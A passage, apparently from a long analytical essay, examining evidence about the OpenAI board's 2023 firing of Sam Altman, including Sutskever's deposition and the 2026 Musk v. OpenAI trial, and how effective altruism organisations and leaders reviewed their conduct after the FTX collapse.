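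Toner's examples vary in strength. Altman more or less accepted her ChatGPT example, but said that ChatGPT was a low-key research release, built on a model that had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked to the board about release plans. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that the strength of the example also depends on what the board normally discussed. Not telling directors about ChatGPT would be striking if they usually heard about matters as minor as the office coffee machine, but much less so if they met once a year to check the accounts.

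OpenAI said it had put the Startup Fund in Altman's name temporarily, for speed, and that he had no financial interest in it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* found no public statement in which he denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. He had truthfully told a Senate hearing that he had no equity. Toner may have been referring to what he told the board in private. She gave no details about the safety processes.

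The charge about Toner's removal was the most damaging, and in 2024 it rested mainly on anonymous sources. They told the New York Times that Altman had told other directors McCauley wanted Toner gone. McCauley called this "absolutely false" when her colleagues asked her. The evaluation noted that the anonymous sources might be Toner and McCauley and called the evidence equivocal, which was fair at the time.

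### Sutskever's memo and deposition

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge found the firing relevant to the case and ordered OpenAI to produce documents about it. On 1 October Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. Until then he had said almost nothing in public about why he voted to fire Altman. A LessWrong user posted part of the record as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

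Before the firing, Sutskever had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo at their request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear. He wanted the directors to fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but he had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

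His testimony makes it hard to attribute the firing to the two EA-linked directors, and it supports Toner's claim that the loss of trust was general.

The rest of the deposition supports WilmerHale's criticism of how the board acted. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever relied on her word alone when he wrote that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

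One of the memo's safety accusations was that Altman had lied to Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through that review, though he had thought he knew at the time. He said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

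Sutskever's testimony against Altman deserves extra weight because it went against his interests. He still held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the board suited OpenAI much better, but he had taken part in the process he called rushed and had little to gain by criticising it.

Sutskever also remembered Toner's paper as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and thought that publishing it while on OpenAI's board was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman was therefore not the only director who had wanted Toner to leave, even if he named the wrong colleague as sharing that view.

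Sutskever's lawyers had withheld a second memo, about Brockman, arguing that Musk's side had never asked for it. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reported that the magistrate judge ordered Sutskever to produce it and to answer more questions about his stake in OpenAI. The district judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order on the memo two weeks later and noted, according to MLex (2025), that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman. The order gave Musk's lawyers the right to read the memo but did not require anyone to publish it.

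### The talks with Anthropic

On the weekend after the firing, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger. News outlets reported the approach within days, and Sutskever later described it under oath. As he remembered it, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner, who supported it most.

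Toner called part of this false in a post that Marketing AI Institute quoted. She wrote that she had not made the call happen, and she disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. She and Sutskever may not disagree about the call, since he had testified that he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first contact, but they do disagree about what the directors wanted. Sutskever was under oath and Toner was not, though he was recalling a chaotic weekend two years earlier and often said he could not remember details.

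OpenAI's lawyer, not Musk's, asked about the merger. She had already asked Sutskever about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy and had him confirm that its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year and opposed the merger, and by his account the proposal came up only after the firing. That counts against the conclusion a listener might have drawn from the lawyer's questions, that EA-linked directors fired Altman to give OpenAI to their friends.

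Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he remembered her putting it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. This exchange is better evidence than the merger talks for the view that the directors cared too little about the company.

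### Testimony at the 2026 trial

The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the WilmerHale review from the jury, partly because he thought OpenAI was being selective about what it disclosed and what it kept privileged. She largely agreed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because that would have required a mini-trial about the investigation. Nobody tested the review in court, and the jurors instead heard from people involved in the firing.

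Murati's recorded testimony, played on 6 May, was the most useful addition because much of Sutskever's memo had come from her, and she could describe first-hand how Altman had treated her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she worried that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and she said he had at times deceived her.

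McCauley's video testimony came the next day. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described "buckets of concerns" about Altman. She said that he resisted oversight and lied, that senior leaders were worried about him, and that the board had heard others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Her testimony makes WilmerHale's finding about safety harder to accept as OpenAI worded it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing.

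According to the same article, McCauley also discussed Altman's false claim to another director that she wanted Toner removed. Her testimony partly answers the 2024 objection about anonymous sources, because she told the story under her own name and under oath. She was better placed to testify about whether she had wanted Toner removed than about what Altman told the other director.

Toner largely repeated what she had said on the podcast. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported her saying that Sutskever had started the process by coming to her with serious concerns, and that a pattern of behaviour led to the firing, not any one act. She added that learning about ChatGPT from Twitter had not surprised her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. By her account, the launch was typical of how little the board was told rather than a special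 betrayal, which raises the question of why the directors had put up with it.

According to California Insider, Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. This denial is about his intentions, so it could be true even if some of what he told the directors was false.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. But Schizer was assuming Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his memo, no longer claimed to know whether the review had happened.

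### A verdict about the deadline

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

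Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued within the time limit, so the case ended before anyone weighed its merits. The verdict therefore did not settle who was right about the firing. A verdict on the merits might not have either, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

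### What came out only because of the lawsuit

The testimony witnesses were compelled to give mostly agreed with what people had already said voluntarily. Toner's sworn testimony in 2026 was much the same as her account on a podcast in 2024. Journalists had also learned a good deal without any power to compel answers. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a long account of the firing, and OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever about two of its claims. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the right moment to replace Altman. He corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

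The lawsuit was most useful for facts that somebody had a reason to leave out. OpenAI's summary contained none of the specific accusations against Altman, and Toner's interview did not mention how little the board had checked them. The following probably became public only because Musk could demand evidence:

- the memo's opening accusation, in Sutskever's own words
- his statement that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year
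- his failure to check Murati's claims with the people concerned
- his earlier support for removing Toner
- his account of how the other directors reacted to the merger proposal
- Murati's criticism of Altman under oath and in her own name

Each side asked questions that helped its case. Musk's lawyers drew out most of the evidence against Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer most of the evidence against the old board. The witnesses' lawyers also limited the answers. Sutskever's lawyer, for example, repeatedly told him not to say how much his stake in OpenAI was worth.

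The lawsuit did not make WilmerHale's evidence public. Sutskever testified that the firm hired for the review had interviewed him, but OpenAI has not published what he said. OpenAI says WilmerHale evaluated the issues people had raised with the old board, which surely included his memo. If so, Taylor and Summers very probably knew of the memo's accusations when they released a summary that mentioned none of them. Whether the lawyers thought the accusations were true is still not public.

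## Reviews by organisations of their own conduct

Lawyers and regulators had asked whether anyone at EV broke the law or neglected a duty, but the leaders of EA organisations could ask more broadly whether they had run their organisations well. In October 2024 Zachary Robinson published a long review of EV in which he conceded that its management had not kept up with its growth. His review was far more detailed than the entries on FTX that CEA and 80,000 Hours added to their public lists of mistakes.

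Robinson joined EV in January 2023, so when he wrote about events before the collapse, he was describing other people's decisions. That probably made it easier to be frank, but he had to rely on what colleagues told him. He thanked 18 people for drafting or commenting on the review, including current and former executives and trustees of EV, and said the review did not represent a consensus.

### How EV worked before the collapse

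EV had set up its systems when it housed a few small projects. By 2022 it housed about a dozen, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. Its one in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project operating in the UK, while EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. Trustees gave EV more time than the directors of a typical nonprofit do, but with so many projects, each got too little oversight. EV also had no policy for what would happen if one project endangered the others by taking foolish risks, attracting bad publicity or running out of money.

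In 2022, some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they were drawing on EV's general funds, which nobody had allotted to them. Robinson called this embarrassing and a clear mistake. EV had also counted on receiving millions more from FTX over the following years. When FTX collapsed, EV lost that expected income and faced claims for the money it had already received.

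Spending promised money before it arrived would have been a mistake even if FTX had been honest, since a donor can pay late or change its plans for innocent reasons. A reader of the review pointed out that cryptocurrency prices were falling. Ether, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, lost about three-fifths of its total value in the year to November 2022, so an honest FTX might have cut its donations sharply. EV now requires projects to keep reserves, which would help with either problem. Robinson did not explain how EV had come to depend so heavily on one donor.

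### What EV changed

| Area | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Two volunteer boards made the decisions | Each charity has a chief executive |
| Choice of trustees | Emphasis on fields like philosophy and familiarity with EA | More weight on operational experience and integrity, and references from people the candidate did not pick |
| Finance | No clear process for a project that ran out of money | Required reserves, stricter budgeting and more experienced finance staff |
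| Donors | A policy existed, but Robinson could not tell how much work went into applying it | Background checks on anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000 |
| Conflicts of interest | A policy that trustees did not regularly discuss | Written declarations, annual reminders and a request for disclosure at every vote |
| Whistleblowing | A policy without clear procedures, which some staff may not have known about | Several contacts, some less involved in EA, and anonymous forms for reaching the boards |
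| EV UK and EV US | An unclear division between the two charities | A written agreement on each board's independence |

The complete turnover of both boards was the most visible change, but it is weaker evidence of reform than the table's other entries. In his Washington Post op-ed, Robinson had described replacing board and staff leaders as part of reforming governance. An anonymous forum user objected in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (July 2024) that Rebecca Kagan had left the EV US board because she thought reform was lacking. The same post quoted Oliver Habryka, who had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff member whom CEA had dismissed over FTX. Robinson's later review supports the critics on this point, because the reasons he gave for the departures, such as burnout and recusal, mostly concern why people wanted to leave. The new way of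 vetting trustees is a real reform, regardless of why the seats became vacant.

The donor checks are the most direct response to FTX. Robinson doubted that they would have uncovered the fraud, because he thought that would have required at least a financial audit by experts. EV's main tool is a commercial database that relies mostly on legal investigations and reports of misbehaviour, so a search on Bankman-Fried in early 2022 would probably have found little.

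EV's greater willingness to judge a donor's character is more promising. It may now refuse money without evidence of a crime, and it keeps a private list of people whose donations it will not accept. In at least one case, a project decided not to approach a potential donor because of the new process. In Bankman-Fried's case, the outcome would have depended on whether the people doing the checks heard about the complaints former colleagues made about him in 2018. Robinson acknowledged that EV may not hear all the relevant private information about a donor, but he did not say what it had heard about Bankman-Fried.

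Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in a small movement, because people who know EA well enough to oversee its charities usually have friends and former employers there. New trustees must now declare investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships. Robinson said they had become so careful that he worried slightly about losing their advice through unnecessary recusals. He had a conflict himself, because he was chief executive of both EV US and one of its projects, CEA. EV had looked for a replacement for him at EV US but found nobody suitable. He wrote that he disclosed conflicts to the board and would recuse himself when appropriate.

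In late 2023 both boards decided to turn all of EV's projects into independent organisations, which Robinson expected to take up to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Leaving would free them from the shared legal risk that had shaped EV's rules on public statements, and dividing EV's money would make each of them a less attractive target for lawsuits.

Breaking up EV probably did more than any other reform to limit the damage another donor like Bankman-Fried could do, because one project's bad donor can no longer endanger a dozen others. But the breakup also meant EV had spent a year improving policies for an organisation that was about to close. Departing projects could copy those policies or rewrite them, so the lasting value of the reforms depends on what each project kept. By October 2024, EV was already giving low priority to reminding staff about the whistleblowing policy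 while it helped projects leave.

### Reforms that were overdue

Robinson wrote that many of the reforms, such as hiring chief executives, "would have been wise even before the FTX crisis". Clarifying the relationship between the two charities had no direct connection with FTX either, and he thought EV could and should have done it long before. He credited FTX and the scrutiny that followed with making EV's leaders examine how the whole organisation worked. He attributed the rewriting of EV's misconduct policies to allegations of sexual misconduct against a trustee of EV UK, and said EV had started reviewing the policies before those allegations became public.

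EV's response to the collapse of FTX is good evidence that a scandal can lead an organisation to examine much more than the scandal itself. EV's boards had begun to discuss reforms before November 2022 but, as Robinson understood it, had mostly not taken significant steps. They might have done so eventually. But within about two months of the collapse, both of EV's charities had chosen interim chief executives, after EV had gone more than a decade without chief executives.

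Reforming in the middle of a crisis was expensive because lawyers charge more for urgent work, and Robinson wrote of a "legal debt" that EV had built up by not hiring its own legal staff earlier. One person he spoke to was excited about a career writing the kind of policies EV needed, but was reluctant to do it under intense scrutiny from regulators. Robinson found that he spent little time on matters explicitly tied to FTX, such as the settlement, and far more on the consequences, such as finding trustees and executives.

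EV also put off other work, including explaining itself to the community. During most of Robinson's time as chief executive, nobody was clearly in charge of EV's overall communications strategy. He had meant to finish drafts about EV's restrictions on public statements, but more urgent work kept coming up. The FTX crisis therefore pushed EV's leaders to repair the organisation's management but left them less time to tell people outside it what had gone wrong.

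Most of Robinson's lessons follow from that experience. He advised organisations to prepare for crises, hire more people than they seem to need, and decide how much risk they will accept before taking on projects with different risk tolerances. In early 2023 someone left EV's team during a lull, thinking they were no longer needed, and several new problems arose almost immediately. He also thought EV should have vetted its outside lawyers as carefully as it would vet a senior employee, because their quality varied widely and changing firms midway would have been slow and costly.

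### Experience or shared values

Robinson's most disputed lesson was that EA organisations give too little weight to experience compared with intelligence and commitment to the movement's values. He thought the right balance depends on the job. An accountant needs training more than a view on how to compare charities, while someone choosing which causes to fund needs to share the funder's values. Lawyers fall in between. An outside specialist may know the law best, but Robinson thought a charity also needs an in-house lawyer who understands its goals and can question the specialist's advice.

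One commenter had once agreed that EV should hire more outside experts and, to support the case, made a spreadsheet of all the major problems at EV that they knew of, noting whether experts from outside EA had helped. Outsiders had done better than EAs in some cases and worse in about as many others. A second commenter had tried a similar exercise and also got mixed results, with stark examples on both sides.

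These counts are the only systematic evidence offered in the discussion, and they should lower confidence in Robinson's lesson, but they do not refute it. Another commenter suggested that outsiders may do poorly when hired to fix a problem that grew out of insiders' ways of working, even if hiring them at the start would have prevented it. Additional experience could also be more valuable to an organisation that has far too little of it, even if experience is not more valuable in general. A reader asked for a public version of the spreadsheet, which would have helped others check how the first commenter had judged each case.

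### What Robinson left out

Robinson excluded "broader cultural lessons for the EA community" from the review. He considered them important, but the review had already taken an immense amount of time, and other people had written about culture. He also left out confidences, sensitive personnel information, and anything he could not share for legal reasons.

Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they leave out most of what a reader would need to learn who at EV had judged Bankman-Fried trustworthy, when, and on what evidence. Robinson could report that EV had only one in-house lawyer without accusing anybody, but explaining why trustees trusted a donor would have meant discussing particular people, some of whom had spoken to Mintz in confidence.

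His use of "we" adds to the difficulty. He warned readers that the term was blurry and sometimes covered decisions EV made before he arrived. He also thought that so many people shared responsibility for certain failures that nobody clearly had to answer for them. This is probably true of how EV gradually ended up with too few managers, but it is less convincing about the grant money that projects spent before receiving it from FTX, because somebody must have approved that spending.

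### The reform project of 2023

Julia Wise, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald tried to look beyond a single organisation. Wise worked on CEA's community health team, which handles concerns about people's behaviour in EA. Gooen ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small research nonprofit, and Donald worked at Open Philanthropy. According to *2023 project on reforms in EA*, they wanted to sort through possible reforms to EA organisations and recommend the most promising.

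Julia Wise (2023) reported interviewing about 20 people in six countries, including current and former leaders of EA organisations, people with experience on boards, and experts on subjects such as whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly all of the previous year's EA Forum posts and comments about reform. Donald separately compiled a long list of the forum's ideas for Open Philanthropy. About a dozen people discussed some of the proposals in a private online group. The project took about two person-months of work, mostly by Wise.

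In November 2023 the group published advice for boards, examples of conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, a guide to whistleblowing, and reflections from staff whose organisations had suffered under bad leadership. The advice it had collected on boards was often to make small, narrow boards larger and give them a wider range of skills.

The group made few bold recommendations. Wise reported that hardly any of the reforms looked clearly beneficial, because thoughtful people disagreed about whether a proposal was promising or might do more harm than good. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly desirable but harder to bring about. The lack of agreement may show that EA is hard to reform. It may also reflect that the group had only two months to assess dozens of proposals.

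The group named four larger projects that it wanted to see but lacked the capacity to carry out:

- more capacity to investigate people or organisations suspected of wrongdoing
- risk management across EA, instead of separately in each organisation
- better advice for organisations on staff policies and employment law
- a comprehensive investigation of the connections between FTX and EA

Wise and Gooen (2023), in *Further possible projects on EA reform*, described many more ideas for reform. A permanent investigation team might vet donors, including those whose business was not obviously shady but could be. Its founders would first estimate how likely the team would have been to catch problems that EA already knew about. This is a good test, but nobody in the group had time to run it. Other ideas included a code of conduct for leaders and an alternative to the community health team for complaints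 about people at EV or Open Philanthropy, because no team can be expected to police its own bosses and main funders. Wise was admitting this about her own position, as a member of the existing team. The list also included difficulties, such as the lack of a clear way to enforce a code of conduct. An employer in California probably could not lawfully punish staff for breaking it outside work.

The FTX scandal created the energy for this project, but many of the ideas had nothing to do with FTX. As with the changes at EV, people used the scandal as an occasion to examine other weaknesses. Wise also worried that the group might have crowded out other people's work, because it had at first called itself the "EA reform taskforce", which made it sound more official and comprehensive than it was. The group did talk to some others who were pursuing their own reforms, but there would be no record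 of anyone who held back because the name led them to assume that somebody was already dealing with the matter.

### The "mistakes" pages

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and 80,000 Hours had both kept public lists of their mistakes for years before FTX collapsed. This is unusual among charities, and some of the admissions are very specific. CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, records that a staff member forgot to check a conference inbox for 36 days in 2021. Most entries explain how CEA fell short and what it did about it.

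The first paragraph of CEA's entry on FTX is about the harm to FTX's customers and how the executives' behaviour made CEA and others reflect on their principles. The second summarises the Mintz investigation. CEA names no mistake of its own in the entry and does not mention that Bankman-Fried had worked for it.

CEA gave a fuller account in another entry on the same page, about women's concerns over a trustee's behaviour. CEA reported that the community health team began to hear of the concerns in 2021, that Wise spoke to the trustee and some of his colleagues that year, and that these steps were inadequate. A comparable entry about Bankman-Fried would say what staff and trustees had heard about him by 2018 and how they responded.

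FTX comes up once more on the page, in an entry about the EA Forum. CEA regretted being slow to deal with the growth in posts about the community itself, the only failure it connected with FTX. The problem became acute when scrutiny increased after the collapse. CEA thought many of the discussions were bad, and users were casting twice as many downvotes. It responded by moving these posts off the front page into their own section. Users may well have preferred the quieter front page, but some of the posts CEA moved would have been attempts to work out what had gone wrong.

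80,000 Hours was more direct, saying in *Our mistakes* that it should not have featured Bankman-Fried prominently on its website and that it deeply regrets doing so. It also said that it had changed how it vets such stories and that it regretted parts of how it handled a podcast interview with him. In an article about how its advice had changed, 80,000 Hours (2023) added that it had linked its reputation with his. These statements clearly admit what it did, but they leave out who chose to feature him and whether those people had heard the complaints from Alameda.

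The anonymous critic of July 2024 focused on facts missing from both pages. According to *We need an independent investigation*, neither organisation had properly disclosed how much Bankman-Fried gave them before he founded Alameda. By May 2017, 80,000 Hours listed him as one of four donors who had each given more than £100,000. It had raised about £1 million in total by the end of 2016, so he had supplied roughly a tenth of its income or more. Michael Lewis reported in his 2023 book *Going Infinite* that Bankman-Fried was also among CEA's biggest donors. The pages also omit that he was CEA's director of development for about two months and that he sat on the EV US board, from 2016 to 2019 by one account.

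The critic is right that these facts belong on the pages. When an organisation praises someone who pays a large part of its budget, readers need to know about the money to judge whether it affected the praise. The board seat is an especially odd omission because CEA's list has an entry about weak board oversight between 2016 and 2019, almost exactly when he is said to have been a member. But the omissions are poor evidence of concealment. The critic found the donations to 80,000 Hours on its own website, and thought it would have been bizarre for either organisation to refuse them at the time. CEA also warned readers that its list was not exhaustive and might be missing mistakes from before its current staff arrived.

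Both organisations had started with statements written within days of the collapse. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned any fraud in its *Statement on recent events* (2022) and wrote that EA was "not about a single individual", but did not mention its own ties to that individual. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), 80,000 Hours promised to think hard about how it should have acted differently, and it partly kept that promise by publishing its regrets in 2023.

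Neither list is likely to grow. 80,000 Hours used to tell readers that it might make further updates, but its page now carries a notice that it is no longer actively maintained and dates from early 2023. The page uses Open Philanthropy's new name, so someone has edited it since then, but the FTX entry has not changed.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a review of its own conduct towards Bankman-Fried, under either its old name or its new one. The same is true of the people who ran the FTX Future Fund. In their resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees and promised to try to answer their questions in a personal capacity. They wrote it in the middle of a crisis and could hardly have included a considered account of their own decisions.

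The Future Fund's staff could have told the most. They had encouraged others to rely on Bankman-Fried's money, so a review could have covered what checks they made before joining and what they did with any warnings. But by the time anyone wanted a review, the fund had no staff to write one, and its former staff had good legal reasons to say little.

Open Philanthropy had fewer obvious questions to answer, since it was another funder and had neither employed nor promoted Sam Bankman-Fried. Gooen guessed that no EA organisation had seriously investigated the movement's relationship with FTX because Open Philanthropy was in some ways FTX's competitor as a funder and CEA had taken a lot of FTX's money. He added that funders are often the most powerful people in EA and do not like others investigating them. Open Philanthropy was evidently thinking about the subject in 2023, since it had Donald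 collect ideas for reform, but it left the public work to a project that amounted to two months of one person's time.

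## Personal accounts by leading figures after FTX

The organisations' reviews left out who had trusted Bankman-Fried and why, which only the people concerned could explain. Between November 2022 and April 2024, five prominent members of the movement gave personal accounts. MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried's foundation and praised him in public. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, the movement's other big funder. Nate Soares knew Bankman-Fried socially, and Benjamin Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, which promoted Bankman-Fried. Toby Ord, one of the Oxford philosophers who started the movement, spoke mostly about ideas.

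### The first statements

MacAskill wrote a Twitter thread within days of the bankruptcy and copied it to the EA Forum as *A personal statement on FTX* (2022). He had just resigned as an adviser to the Future Fund, but he based his account of the collapse on public reports. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had abandoned the principles of EA. He cited his own book and Ord's to show that the movement had warned against using good ends to excuse bad means.

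This described EA's values, but not MacAskill's own actions. He conceded that he would be ashamed if goodwill from his ideas had helped to hide a fraud. He also now believed he had been "probably wrong" to think it speculative that people might misuse those ideas.

MacAskill did not mention the 2018 dispute at Alameda, or what he had checked before joining the Future Fund. Commenters asked about both, and about text messages in which he had offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. The husband of Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried, wrote that she and many others had left at least partly over Bankman-Fried's business ethics. Another commenter replied that MacAskill could hardly have been unaware of this, and owed people an explanation for staying so close to Bankman-Fried. Semafor reported on the dispute on 18 November in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam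 Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022).

That same day, Karnofsky (2022) explained in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* why he would wait weeks or months before saying what had gone wrong. He said his first reactions to news tended to be emotional and to overcorrect. He expected reporters looking for a juicy story to move on. He admitted that he cared about bad press and would not stop caring, so he thought he would write more honestly once there was less of it to fear.

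Karnofsky's argument is candid, but waiting has a drawback he did not discuss. People with a fair claim to an answer also lose interest after a few months, and an author who waits for the pressure to drop may find it easier to leave things out.

Karnofsky shared his reflections on 21 March 2023, in a comment under the old post. He wrote that he had had "some concerns about SBF and FTX" but had largely thought the situation was not his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either. He wished he had asked whether it was bad that Bankman-Fried was becoming so closely associated with EA, and whether to distance the movement from him.

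This is one of the most important admissions in the accounts, since few people were better placed to act on a concern. But he did not say what the concerns were or who had raised them. Six days earlier, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* had named him among the people Mac Aulay and others warned in 2018. He had not responded to the magazine's questions, and in his comment he neither confirmed nor denied its report.

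### Soares on his own reasoning

Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the most detailed account of one person's thinking. He drafted *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023) in November 2022 but shelved it because much of what he knew was confidential. He published it in February 2023, under his forum name So8res, after Rob Bensinger suggested that accounts like his would help people see who had known what.

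Soares heard in early 2018 that several of his friends had left Alameda on bad terms. He did not ask for details, partly because he assumed the firm was finished. In late 2020 a friend told him stories that gave him the impression that Bankman-Fried was ruthless and willing to break handshake agreements. Soares urged the friend to speak out and offered support. The friend replied that several people in the community had already heard the stories, to no effect.

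The friend also asked whether it would be good or bad for Bankman-Fried to become very successful, and Soares said probably good. Soares later decided that he had answered the wrong question. He had thought his friend was asking whether Bankman-Fried secretly had selfish aims, and he believed Bankman-Fried's aims were altruistic. His friend's point was that Bankman-Fried did harm in pursuing those altruistic aims.

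Soares described his mistake as pitting his evidence against itself. He had weighed the stories of Bankman-Fried's bad behaviour against the signs of his good intentions and concluded that he was uncertain. But both made sense together if Bankman-Fried had good intentions and unscrupulous methods. Soares compared this to having strong evidence that Mars is in the east and nearly as strong evidence that it is in the west, and leaning slightly towards east without wondering whether Mars moves.

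He left out names and most of what his friends had told him, so nobody can use his account to establish what happened at Alameda. He also doubted that he could have changed much. The account is valuable because he traced his failure to particular moments. In a comment under the post, he compared many of EA's reactions to FTX to a gambler who bets on 32, sees the ball land on 23 and wishes he had bet on 23. The gambler would learn more by remembering the qualm he suppressed just before betting.

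### General lessons from Ord and Todd

In the opening talk at an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2023, Ord said that he had paid attention to the problems of the movement's sudden wealth, especially the large sums going into politics, but that the collapse had still blindsided him. He said little about his own dealings with Bankman-Fried and focused on how EA should move forward.

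Ord's explanation drew on his doctoral work on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. A naive utilitarian tries to calculate the consequences of each decision and breaks ordinary moral rules whenever the calculation favours it. Utilitarian philosophers have warned against this for about two centuries, because people calculate badly and the rules reflect a lot of experience. Ord thought that Bankman-Fried, who was a committed utilitarian before he had heard of EA, had probably dismissed those warnings as soft. He wished that he and others had stated EA's own warnings more clearly.

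Ord proposed paying more attention to character. He pictured it as a number that multiplies a person's impact and can be negative, so bad character matters more when someone's plans are bigger. Some listeners thought he had missed an opportunity to discuss governance from the movement's most prominent platform. One pointed out that, if TIME was right, people had known plenty about Bankman-Fried's character and that knowledge had not been enough.

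Todd wrote most of *My updates after FTX* (2023) in January of that year. He listed 22 changes of mind, speaking for himself and not for 80,000 Hours. He would now assume that more than 1% of the people EA attracts are dangerous, meaning ambitious and also reckless, deceptive or self-deluded. He would no longer assume someone was trustworthy because they were in EA. He thought that more than half of the community-building efforts funded in 2022 might not deserve funding in future.

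Todd came closest to Soares's standard when he described his own bias. He had wanted EA to be "winning" and had taken Bankman-Fried's fortune as evidence of competence. He proposed to look harder at anyone on his own side who seemed to be doing unusually well, a rule someone could have followed in 2021.

In the comments on *My updates after FTX*, Todd shared 80,000 Hours' regret about promoting Bankman-Fried and thought he should have investigated more. Critics asked what he had heard. One pointed out that some of the organisation's staff had been among those who left Alameda thinking badly of Bankman-Fried, and found it strange that a list of mistakes omitted this. Another objected that its podcast had promoted a false picture of Bankman-Fried as a frugal billionaire who drove a Corolla. Rob Wiblin, who had conducted the interview, replied that he had believed the press reports and that,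 as far as he could remember, nobody had contacted him afterwards to correct them.

### MacAskill's answers in 2024

MacAskill did not speak at length about FTX until April 2024, after the Mintz investigation and the bankruptcy settlement were over. He discussed it on several podcasts, including Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), and collected his main points in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He wrote much of the post as replies to questions people had asked him.

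Stuart Buck asked on the EA Forum why MacAskill was trying to "ingratiate himself with Elon Musk" so that Bankman-Fried could put billions of dollars into buying Twitter, and what analysis showed this was the best use of EA money. MacAskill replied that it would have been an investment, not a donation. Bankman-Fried thought Twitter could earn much more than it did, and that blockchain technology might help moderate content. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and had only wanted to introduce the two men. Musk had pledged to give away at least half of a fortune then worth more than $200 billion, and MacAskill hoped to influence where the money went.

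He was right about the investment, which answers much of Buck's question. Some readers thought the blockchain idea was obviously unworkable. One said that an introduction takes almost no effort and didn't need that justification, and was more worried that MacAskill still offered it.

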